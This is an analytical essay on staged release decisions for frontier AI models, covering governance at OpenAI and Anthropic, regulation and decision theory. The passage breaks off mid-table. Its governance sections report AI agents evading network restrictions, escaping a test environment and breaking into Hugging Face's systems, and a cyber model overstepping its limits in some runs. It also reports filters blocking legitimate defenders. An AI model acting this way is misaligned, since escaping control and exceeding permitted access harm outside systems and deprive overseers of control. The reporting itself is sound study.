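# Consistency in staged release decisions about frontier AI models

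## What is a staged release, and what does it trade off?

A staged release gives people access to an AI model in steps instead of all at once. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, usually give access first to their own staff, then to a group of vetted outside users, and then to the general public. Some go further and publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with the right hardware run a copy. The model must pass a release gate between stages, where a named person or body either approves the next step or issues a hold, which keeps the model at its current stage.

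OpenAI reached such a gate in the autumn of 2026 with GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its main model, GPT-6 Astra, trained to find and exploit security flaws. It could give the model to vetted security teams at once and to the public a month later, or never. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on November 5 OpenAI gave the model to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its access tier for authorised security work, and said that all approved customers of that tier would follow within weeks. OpenAI announced no plan for release beyond that tier. Its researchers had by then used the model to find 81 unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and to help develop working exploits for 948 in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. An attacker who had such a list first could use the flaws before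 maintainers repaired them.

### From internal use to downloadable weights

During internal use, the developer's staff test the model and apply it to their own projects. They learn what it can do under conditions they control, but only on the tasks they think to try. Internal use can still harm outsiders. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that test versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got into other companies' online platforms. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites one such incident, at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, as a reason to strengthen safeguards throughout training. Holding a model at this stage also carries a risk, because a developer can switch off a model that misbehaves but cannot recall weights that a thief has copied.

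Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has added a waiting period to the internal stage. Its researchers will wait 14 days before using newly trained models to work on future ones, Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about external releases, although the most advanced systems often run internally first.

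Vetted outside users try the model on real systems that the developer's staff would never see. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to a consortium of technology companies under the name Project Glasswing (InfoQ, *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access*, 2026). Few people can misuse the model at this stage, and the developer can revoke access. However, the developer cannot see everything users do, and Solaiman points out in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that they may share a screen or a login with unvetted people. The evidence may also have gaps, because testers may fear losing early access if they publish unflattering results. Partly for that reason, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose the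 testers.

At the public stage, the model still runs on the developer's machines, and people reach it through a chat window or an API, which lets other software call the model. The developer sees the full range of uses only at this stage, including uses nobody planned. The people at risk include many who never use the model, such as the owners of attacked systems and the targets of fraud. The developer can still limit, monitor and withdraw access, and a government can order a restriction. The US government did so days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Withdrawing access does not take back what users have already obtained. Some groups also try to distil a model, which means training another model on its outputs. CNA reports that OpenAI sees a growing number of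 misuse attempts, including distillation.

Publishing a model's weights lets independent researchers study it far more closely than they could through an API. It also ends the developer's control, because users can remove the content filters and the developer cannot track what they do or recall the copies. Sometimes the weights become public earlier than planned. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and meant to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to Solaiman.

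Different abilities of the same model can be at different release stages at the same time. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in September 2026, with paying ChatGPT users and API developers to follow "in the coming days", but kept the strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

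### Thresholds, safeguards and the risk that remains

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a developer defines in advance and that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity as one that can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards before deployment for models at the "High" level, and also during development for models at the Critical level. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve developers' safety policies, nine of which contain capability thresholds.

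Safeguards are measures that reduce the harm a model can do, such as trained refusals, monitoring, access limits and security. Who gets access to a model can depend heavily on them. In April, Anthropic judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of Fable 5's class. Yet less than three months later it released Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards that stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that on the same day Anthropic launched Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The two models had much the same underlying ability.

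Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. According to OpenAI figures in International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, GPT-5.6 Cyber overstepped its limits in 5.51% of the runs that were graded, while its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, did so in only 0.07%. At GPT-6 Cyber's rate, a million runs would still produce 700 cases, and the rate doesn't measure how severe they would be. The test left out the safety instructions that accompany the model in deployment, so customers may see fewer cases. Ziosi and colleagues write that established risk management calls for a new assessment after safeguards are added, and that AI developers often leave no margin in their thresholds for safeguards that fail or tests that miss something.

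Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what is already available from other models and tools. When OpenAI released the second-smallest version of its text generator GPT-2 in May 2019, it argued in an update to *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that many others could already train a similarly capable system, so the release would change little. A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline chosen. For help with biological weapons, OpenAI's current policy uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline, while Google DeepMind's uses a world without generative AI. A developer that used what rivals offered last month could find a much smaller marginal risk for the same model.

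### GPT-2 and the gradient of release

The term "staged release" entered the debate about language models with GPT-2. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It published a version with 124 million parameters instead, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the nine months were meant to give OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits, using findings from smaller models to guide decisions on larger ones, and to give the public time to adapt. In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter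 version could still change its plan for the full version.

Four research partners studied the model in the meantime. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text. The average scores were 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the largest version. But a group at the Middlebury Institute that studies terrorism trained GPT-2 further on extremist texts and showed that it could then produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised the largest model's text about 95% of the time, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used on its own. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

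That last finding cannot settle whether the delay worked, because it is equally consistent with the delay having prevented misuse and with there having been little to prevent. Solaiman and colleagues also acknowledged that their monitoring of public forums would miss states and skilled criminals. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described academics' reaction in the first days as largely negative; some thought the model was nothing special and the secrecy was a bid for media attention. Within months students had replicated GPT-2, and one group published a similar model. By November OpenAI was no longer the only possible supplier of a model like the largest GPT-2, and other developers had released larger ones. OpenAI kept to its plan partly to give the field a complete test case.

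The GPT-2 stages differed from those of 2026 in two ways. OpenAI released progressively larger versions of GPT-2, so it had to infer how a larger version would behave from a smaller one, whereas vetted users of Astra in 2026 worked with much the same model that the public would receive. Each GPT-2 stage also put weights on the internet, so OpenAI could not undo any of the four steps.

Four years later Solaiman, who had led the GPT-2 report, described release as a gradient with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API access, downloadable, and fully open. More open releases make outside audits and research easier but risks harder to control, while more closed releases concentrate power in the few companies that can build such systems. She also roughly estimated that a stage must last at least several weeks, often months and sometimes years, for anyone to learn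 about a model's effects on society. The interval of days that OpenAI announced for Astra looks very short by that standard. It could be long enough to find a faulty filter or a shared password, but hardly long enough to learn how fraud or security work changes once millions of people have the model.

### When staging adds little

Some people who take severe risks seriously doubt that staging does much. Most new models advance only slightly on what the public already has. Releasing such a model to only a few users at first prevents little harm and makes the others wait for no good reason. A developer that tests thoroughly for dangerous abilities, leaves a safety margin and monitors use after release would also learn little from a small pilot. On this view, staging makes up for weak testing and monitoring, and a developer would do better to improve those.

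The doubt is reasonable for a minor update, but it is weaker for larger jumps in capability, and some jumps in 2026 were large. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview broadly outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months old. In OpenAI's own unverified results on a test of exploiting specified vulnerabilities, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor from three months earlier. Other safety work did not go well enough to make staging unnecessary, since some of the year's break-ins happened during testing. Small steps also add up. GPT-2's credibility score rose by only 0.19 points in the last step, but by 0.84 points over the two steps after the May release. The argument also applies less well to releasing weights, because a developer that slightly underestimates a model cannot correct the mistake afterward.

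### What a gate decision trades

Releasing a model more widely can benefit users, bring in revenue, support defensive use and show how the model behaves in practice. It also risks misuse by people and unauthorised action by the model, and it may be impossible to undo. The same trait can contribute to both the benefits and the risks. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 although the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which customers want from a model that works alone. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had to balance that persistence against unauthorised behaviour, and that its head of safety systems said the version "didn't quite meet the bar".

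Delaying a release costs money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays" when the company paused the general release of new advanced models and put off training its next one by six weeks. He considers six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after it scrapped the previous version, and days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Bloomberg notes that the two companies were competing hard for business customers, but the timing alone does not show that competition influenced the decision.

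Withholding or restricting a model can also leave people exposed to harm. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that network defenders met high refusal rates across frontier models in 2026, because filters that stop an attacker from probing a system also stop someone who wants to repair it. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would block some legitimate work on closing vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If an attacker breaks into a hospital through a flaw that a defender could have found with the model, that harm is as permanent as a leak of weights. The people harmed by a hold are harder to identify than those harmed by a release.

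People can reasonably weigh these things differently. The problem arises when a developer releases a model on one occasion and holds it back on another, even though the model's abilities, safeguards and likely users are the same and the developer can't point to any change in the evidence or its stated values. Something else must then have affected the decision, perhaps how the options were worded, who was in the room or a rival's launch that week.

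## Who decides on a release, and who can stop it?

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether to release a model, or names someone else to decide. An internal safety group advises, and a committee of the board oversees the decision and can halt the release. Anthropic divides these roles similarly. Executives who are free to accept or reject advice can treat the same evidence differently from one month to the next.

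### How a decision moves through OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps for models that might cause "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release outside the company, to powerful new agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that only staff will use, and to major changes in access to an existing model, such as publishing its weights. These rules date from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) wrote in May 2026 that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

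Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that looks much better than the last one at breaking into computer systems. Staff first run automated tests, having decided in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a capability threshold. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper testing, such as trials with outside experts. Because the group also considers other evidence, including how reliable the tests were, two models with the same score could receive different classifications, and the difference may or may not be justified.

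If a model has crossed a threshold, the group also receives a report on safeguards. In it, staff list how the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each harm, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the remaining risk. The group also considers what other developers have already released. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or different conditions of access. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

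OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate then makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. Executives can also decide without involving the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". They appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who has the final say within the group. Under these rules, a chief executive could overrule the group and then decline to reappoint its members when their terms end.

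Other provisions in the framework would make that harder to do quietly. OpenAI keeps a record of the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits on sensitive information. Any employee can report a suspected breach. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for going ahead with major releases, although it may shorten or redact them to protect safety or intellectual property.

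### Reviews between the stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on November 18, 2026, divides how a model is handled into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

During research, OpenAI runs a new model in an environment without internet access. Before the model leaves that environment, staff test whether it behaves as they intend and whether monitors can follow its actions. Some of these tests replay records of work done with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to act. OpenAI considers leaving the environment a large change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before a public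 release, staff run further tests, including automated attacks, and review the monitoring alerts from internal use. Outside testers also examine the most capable models.

According to 日本時事新聞's paraphrase, the Safety Advisory Group "may" check the decisions at each stage, while the board's safety committee oversees them. Taken literally, this means a model could go from research to internal use without the group reviewing it. The 2025 framework is stricter, since it makes the group responsible for reviewing every deployment within its scope. The two accounts are consistent if reviews are optional only for minor models and routine steps. An optional review would not satisfy the framework for a powerful new agent that staff will use across the company.

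Someone must also be able to stop a model that is already running. OpenAI has built a central system, the Control Room, that cuts off the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order, but someone must first decide to give that order. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training got past the network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took 2.5 hours to stop the run. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

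During that pause, OpenAI proposed an earlier check. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

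### The board's power to halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company's business arm, OpenAI Group PBC. According to the foundation, the committee governs safety and security practices at both organizations. Under the 2025 framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports from executives, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. As written, this gives the power of reversal to the full board, not to the committee alone.

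In September 2024, OpenAI had similarly said that the committee would, "along with the full board", oversee launches and have the authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns, according to The Verge. The reporter questioned the committee's independence because its members also sat on the board. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had left the committee by then.

The committee's clearest authority dates from October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business and needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, stated that the committee would be able to require safety measures, including halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had investigated the restructuring for a year and a half, and said that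 he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). It is harder for OpenAI to go back on what it told the two states than to revise its own framework, which it can do at any time.

The public does not know how often the committee has used this power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, said in a November 2025 interview that the committee could ask for releases to wait until safeguards were ready. He declined to say whether it had ever halted one, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee approves everything or secures changes in private.

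Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had evaluated frontier models for the US government, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI developers, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He urged the rest of the world to judge them by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee's work is hard to judge by that standard while its decisions remain secret.

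### When directors found out too late

An episode from late 2022, before the committee existed, shows how little a board's formal power can matter. Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 on users in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Keach Hagey recounts in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, that an OpenAI employee told one of the independent directors about the test in a hallway, just after a six-hour board meeting at which the executives had not mentioned it.

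The other episode was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said in 2024 that the board received no advance notice and learned of the launch on Twitter. ChatGPT ran on a model closely related to ones that developers could already use, and OpenAI presented it as a research preview, so the executives may not have thought it needed the board's attention. Even so, this meant the executives were deciding which decisions the board would hear about. The directors could dismiss Altman, and briefly did so a year later, but they could not use that power to shape a release they didn't know was coming.

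Information can also fail to reach executives. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight" and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped the test environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

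A court has yet to test these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's technical report gives some support to the claim about early signs. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, staff began treating a failing internal service as a security incident on July 5, and agents had been using that service to pass messages and reach the internet. This shows that staff knew something was wrong, but not that they understood what it was, and a board committee that depends on staff for its information would have known even less.

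### Anthropic and other developers

Anthropic's rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. Under the version that took effect in October 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether a model had reached a capability threshold and whether to go ahead. Before proceeding, they had to share their reasoning and evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its directors. An ordinary release did not require the consent of the board or the Trust.

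Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes Risk Reports, which quantify the risk across all its deployed models. An April revision allowed the Trust to request an outside review of these reports, gave it the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers, and required regular briefings (Anthropic, 2026). These powers give trustees more influence over the evidence than over the release itself. If they doubt the executives' account, they can seek a second opinion from reviewers the Trust has approved. The Trust's power to elect directors is greater, but changing a board takes time, and two stages of a release can be only days apart.

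The executives also keep wide discretion to hold back a model. Under another April revision, Anthropic may pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. The revision doesn't specify what would make a pause appropriate, so the policy alone can't show whether the company treats similar cases alike.

In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The disclosure is useful to outsiders, but the conclusion that these lapses posed minimal risk was Anthropic's own. In February 2026 Anthropic gave employees more ways to report suspected violations, including informal inquiries.

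Other developers have described their arrangements in less detail. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework leaves decisions on its most dangerous models to corporate councils, which must find the safety case adequate before a general release. Under Meta's 2025 framework, reviewers assess the residual risk, and a leadership team then approves the model, asks for more testing or requires more safeguards. xAI's framework makes employees called "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers, such as cyberattacks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight among the features it finds across the industry, but a risk owner has a very different role from a board committee that can halt a release.

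In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern that process. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 52%, so the weaknesses were widespread. The scores measure what companies have written down, so they would underrate a careful company with a brief policy and overrate one that ignored an impressive policy.

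### Should the advisers have a veto?

Critics of OpenAI's arrangement can point out that its safety advisers cannot stop a release. The executives appoint them and can ignore them or decide without them. Advisers who want to keep their influence may also soften their advice or save their objections for the worst cases. The written record would then show them agreeing with the executives even when they had serious doubts.

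The usual argument against a veto is that somebody must be clearly responsible. If the group could block a release, an executive could blame it for approving a model that later caused harm. The group would not have to answer to customers or defenders who went without a useful model. A veto also can prevent a reckless release but not a needless hold. One person who makes the decision and accepts the residual risk in writing can less easily blame others.

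This reply is convincing only if someone can hold that person to account in time. At OpenAI the board committee can do so because, unlike the advisers, it can halt a release. But it must first learn that there is a disagreement. The 2025 framework gives the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it ask for reports, but does not require executives to alert it when they overrule the advisers. OpenAI could close this gap, without giving the advisers a veto, if it required executives to send the committee their written reasons before overruling them. When the release includes model weights, a report afterwards would come too late to change anything.

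Outside assessors may also make safety advice harder to ignore. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors that will work inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will have access to some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems. METR, for example, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers. OpenAI expects public reports to follow.

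OpenAI makes the decision to release, so the assessors' influence comes from what they can see and publish. The company has set rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication. The timing matters most here, because a critical report published after a launch is too late to affect that release, though it can inform the next decision.

### What outside rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes close to regulating the release decision. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory promises to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the most serious risks acceptable, by criteria it set in advance and with a margin for error. Otherwise it must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it. It must also say who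 in the company oversees these risks and who manages them, and report to the EU's AI Office on each model by its release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Each developer writes its own criteria, so two signatories could reach opposite decisions about similar models and both comply.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals mainly with disclosure and doesn't require any official to approve a release. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or to use it extensively inside the company. A developer that skips its published review procedure breaks the law, although it can avoid this by writing a vaguer procedure. Developers must also publish a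 report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, notify the state of critical safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets the European and Californian rules. In it, the company commits to estimating the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These estimates could help an outsider compare one release decision with the next if OpenAI makes them the same way each time.

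New York came closer to regulating release decisions directly. The version of the RAISE Act that the state's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, drops that prohibition and follows California's approach, requiring developers to publish frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

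President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. ITPro reports that OpenAI linked its use of embedded assessors to its commitment under the accord to have its safety controls independently assessed. Under the accord, boards and the public could learn more about a model without anyone outside the company gaining a say in its release.

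California's lawsuit could constrain OpenAI's decisions more than any of the state's disclosure rules. Bonta argues that the company's practices endanger the public and amount to a public nuisance, and he has asked the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up the resulting profits. Because the case concerns how OpenAI develops and tests its models, an order could impose conditions on a model long before anyone proposes to release it.

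## What would make a series of release decisions consistent?

In decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, a decision-maker is consistent if its preferences fit together in certain ways, whatever those preferences are. Theorists usually have a single person in mind, so treating a board as one decision-maker with one set of preferences is a simplification.

A board might have three options for a finished model: full release (F), limited access (L) and a hold (H). For any two options A and B, A ≽ B means the board considers A at least as good as B, A ≻ B means it considers A better, and A ~ B means it considers them equally good.

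### Five requirements

Completeness means that the board can compare any two options. For all A and B, A ≽ B, B ≽ A, or both. A board's preferences are incomplete if it can't say whether giving a model to hospital security teams would be better than keeping it in-house, worse, or exactly as good.

Transitivity rules out circular rankings. If a board considers full release at least as good as limited access, and limited access at least as good as a hold, it must consider full release at least as good as a hold. In symbols, if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

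Under independence, whatever two options have in common should not affect the choice between them. Suppose a board prefers limited access to full release, then learns that there is a 30% chance the government will block the model whichever option the board chooses. The chance is the same for both options, so the board should still prefer limited access. In symbols, pA + (1 − p)C is a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If A ≽ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C for any third option C and any probability p.

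Invariance to description means that a decision does not depend on how the options are worded. If descriptions d and d′ assign the same probabilities to the same outcomes, the board is indifferent between them (d ~ d′). For example, a filter that stops 98% of dangerous requests lets 2% through, so a board that would approve it under the first description should also approve it under the second. People in framing experiments often choose differently when only the wording changes.

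A board should also stick to its plans unless it learns something new. Suppose that in March it decides to release a model to the public if four weeks with vetted users pass without a serious incident. If they do, and the board learns nothing else important, it should release the model. More formally, let ≻₀ be the board's ranking at the start and ≻₁ its ranking later. If A ≻₀ B on the supposition that E happens, and the board then learns only E, consistency requires that A ≻₁ B.

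### Expected utility

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about decision-makers who meet requirements of this kind. Such a decision-maker chooses as if it gave every outcome a utility, a number for how good it considers that outcome, and then picked the option with the highest expected utility:

EU(A) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

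Option A has possible outcomes o₁ to oₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ and utilities u(o₁) to u(oₙ). A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B).

Suppose a board gives a successful public release a utility of 1 and a severe attack a utility of 0. To place a hold on this scale, the directors consider what chance of success would make a release as good as a hold. If they settle on 99%, the hold has a utility of 0.99. They should then release a model that has a 0.5% chance of leading to a severe attack, because releasing it has an expected utility of 0.995, and hold back one with a 2% chance, because releasing it has an expected utility of only 0.98. The end points 0 and 1 are arbitrary, and another pair would give the same ranking. For that reason, the board cannot simply add up its directors' separate scales. Two directors may give identical numbers even if one thinks much more is at stake than the other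 does.

The theorem assumes completeness, transitivity and independence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. It also assumes continuity, which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B. Invariance needs no separate assumption, because the theorem defines options by their outcomes and probabilities, however they are worded.

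The requirement about plans applies only to a series of choices, such as a staged release. The economist Peter Hammond argued that only a decision-maker who maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by the standard rule of probability can always carry out the plan it judged best at the start. Theorists who reject independence dispute his assumptions.

### Six weeks around a circle

A board might have a hold in place while it plans a launch. When the directors compare limited access (L) with the hold (H), they discuss users and prefer limited access. When they compare full release (F) with limited access, they discuss rivals and prefer full release. When they compare the hold with full release, they discuss harm and prefer the hold. Their preferences are then L ≻ H, F ≻ L and H ≻ F, which violates transitivity. A majority vote can produce the same cycle even if no single director's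 preferences contain one.

Each change of plan takes two weeks of preparation. The board switches from the hold to limited access, then to full release, and then back to the hold, each time because it prefers the new plan. It ends up with the plan it started with and has lost six weeks. Anthropic's chief executive considered a delay of that length substantial.

Some philosophers see nothing wrong with such preferences in themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a buyer who compares one pair of cars on speed, the next pair on safety and the last on beauty. Larry Temkin has argued that transitivity need not hold when different features matter in different comparisons. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better" means. He holds that a fully described option cannot become more or less desirable just because someone compares it with a different alternative.

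The lost six weeks suggest another defence of transitivity, the money-pump argument. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a dean who offers a new professor three contracts in turn. The professor's preferences run in a circle, so he pays $20 for each exchange and ends up with his original contract and $60 less. Proponents conclude that his preferences are irrational because they led him to pay for a contract he could have kept for free.

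One objection is that a board could see the circle coming. If the directors know all three proposals in advance, they can work backwards from the last. They would accept a switch from full release back to a hold, so a move from limited access to full release would end in a hold. They like a hold less than limited access, so they would refuse that move. Knowing this, they would make only the first switch. They would lose two weeks but end up with limited access, which they prefer to the original plan.

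Gustafsson answers by changing the order of the offers. Suppose the board has a hold in place and knows that it may meet three times:

- At the first meeting, it can spend two weeks' work on a formal decision that fixes the hold and ends the matter.
- If it declines, it will consider a free switch to full release at the second meeting.
- If it declines that too, it will consider a free switch to limited access at the third.

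At the third meeting, the board would choose limited access over the hold. At the second, it is therefore choosing between full release and, in effect, limited access, and it would choose full release. At the first, it must choose between full release and a hold that loses two weeks. It prefers the hold, and will accept the loss if that preference is strong enough. This time the board loses the two weeks because it looked ahead, when it could have had the same hold without losing them by declining all three proposals.

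The board could try to escape by resolving in advance to decline everything. But at the third meeting it would prefer limited access, so keeping its resolution would mean choosing against its own preference. If the resolution changed its preferences instead, the board would escape only because its preferences were no longer circular. Gustafsson adds that having adopted a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it. The fifth requirement is compatible with this, because a board whose values and evidence stay the same will still want to do what it planned. If the board foresees that it won't want to, it can bind itself in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the sirens.

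Philosophers disagree about how much a money pump proves. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Wlodek Rabinowicz questions whether being exploitable shows that someone is irrational. He accepts that a resolute chooser cannot be exploited, but argues that rationality does not require resoluteness. Isaac Levi went further and held that money-pump arguments are invalid when the choices are spread over time. Rabinowicz disputes this in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006).

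An AI developer is also unlikely to meet this exact series of proposals, but Gustafsson argues that whether someone is rational should not depend on the luck of avoiding it. A more ordinary problem for a board whose preferences run in a circle is that whoever decides which two options it compares last can get any of the three results. Executives who set the agenda could therefore steer the board without misleading it about any facts.

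### Allais's problem and a certain small harm

The French economist Maurice Allais challenged independence in 1953 with two pairs of lotteries. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of 100 tickets. People first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many take the certain $2,400. They then choose between a lottery that pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and nothing on 66, and one that pays $2,500 on 33 and nothing on 67. Many of the same people choose the lottery with the $2,500 prize.

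A release decision can have the same structure. Suppose that restricting a model does a small but certain harm, because some defenders cannot use it to repair their systems. Full release avoids that harm but has a small chance of leading to a severe attack. There is also a 66% chance that the board's choice will make no difference. In the first case, this is because a government order will restrict the model anyway. In the second, it is because thieves have stolen a similar model from another company and will carry out a severe attack whatever the board does.

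| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
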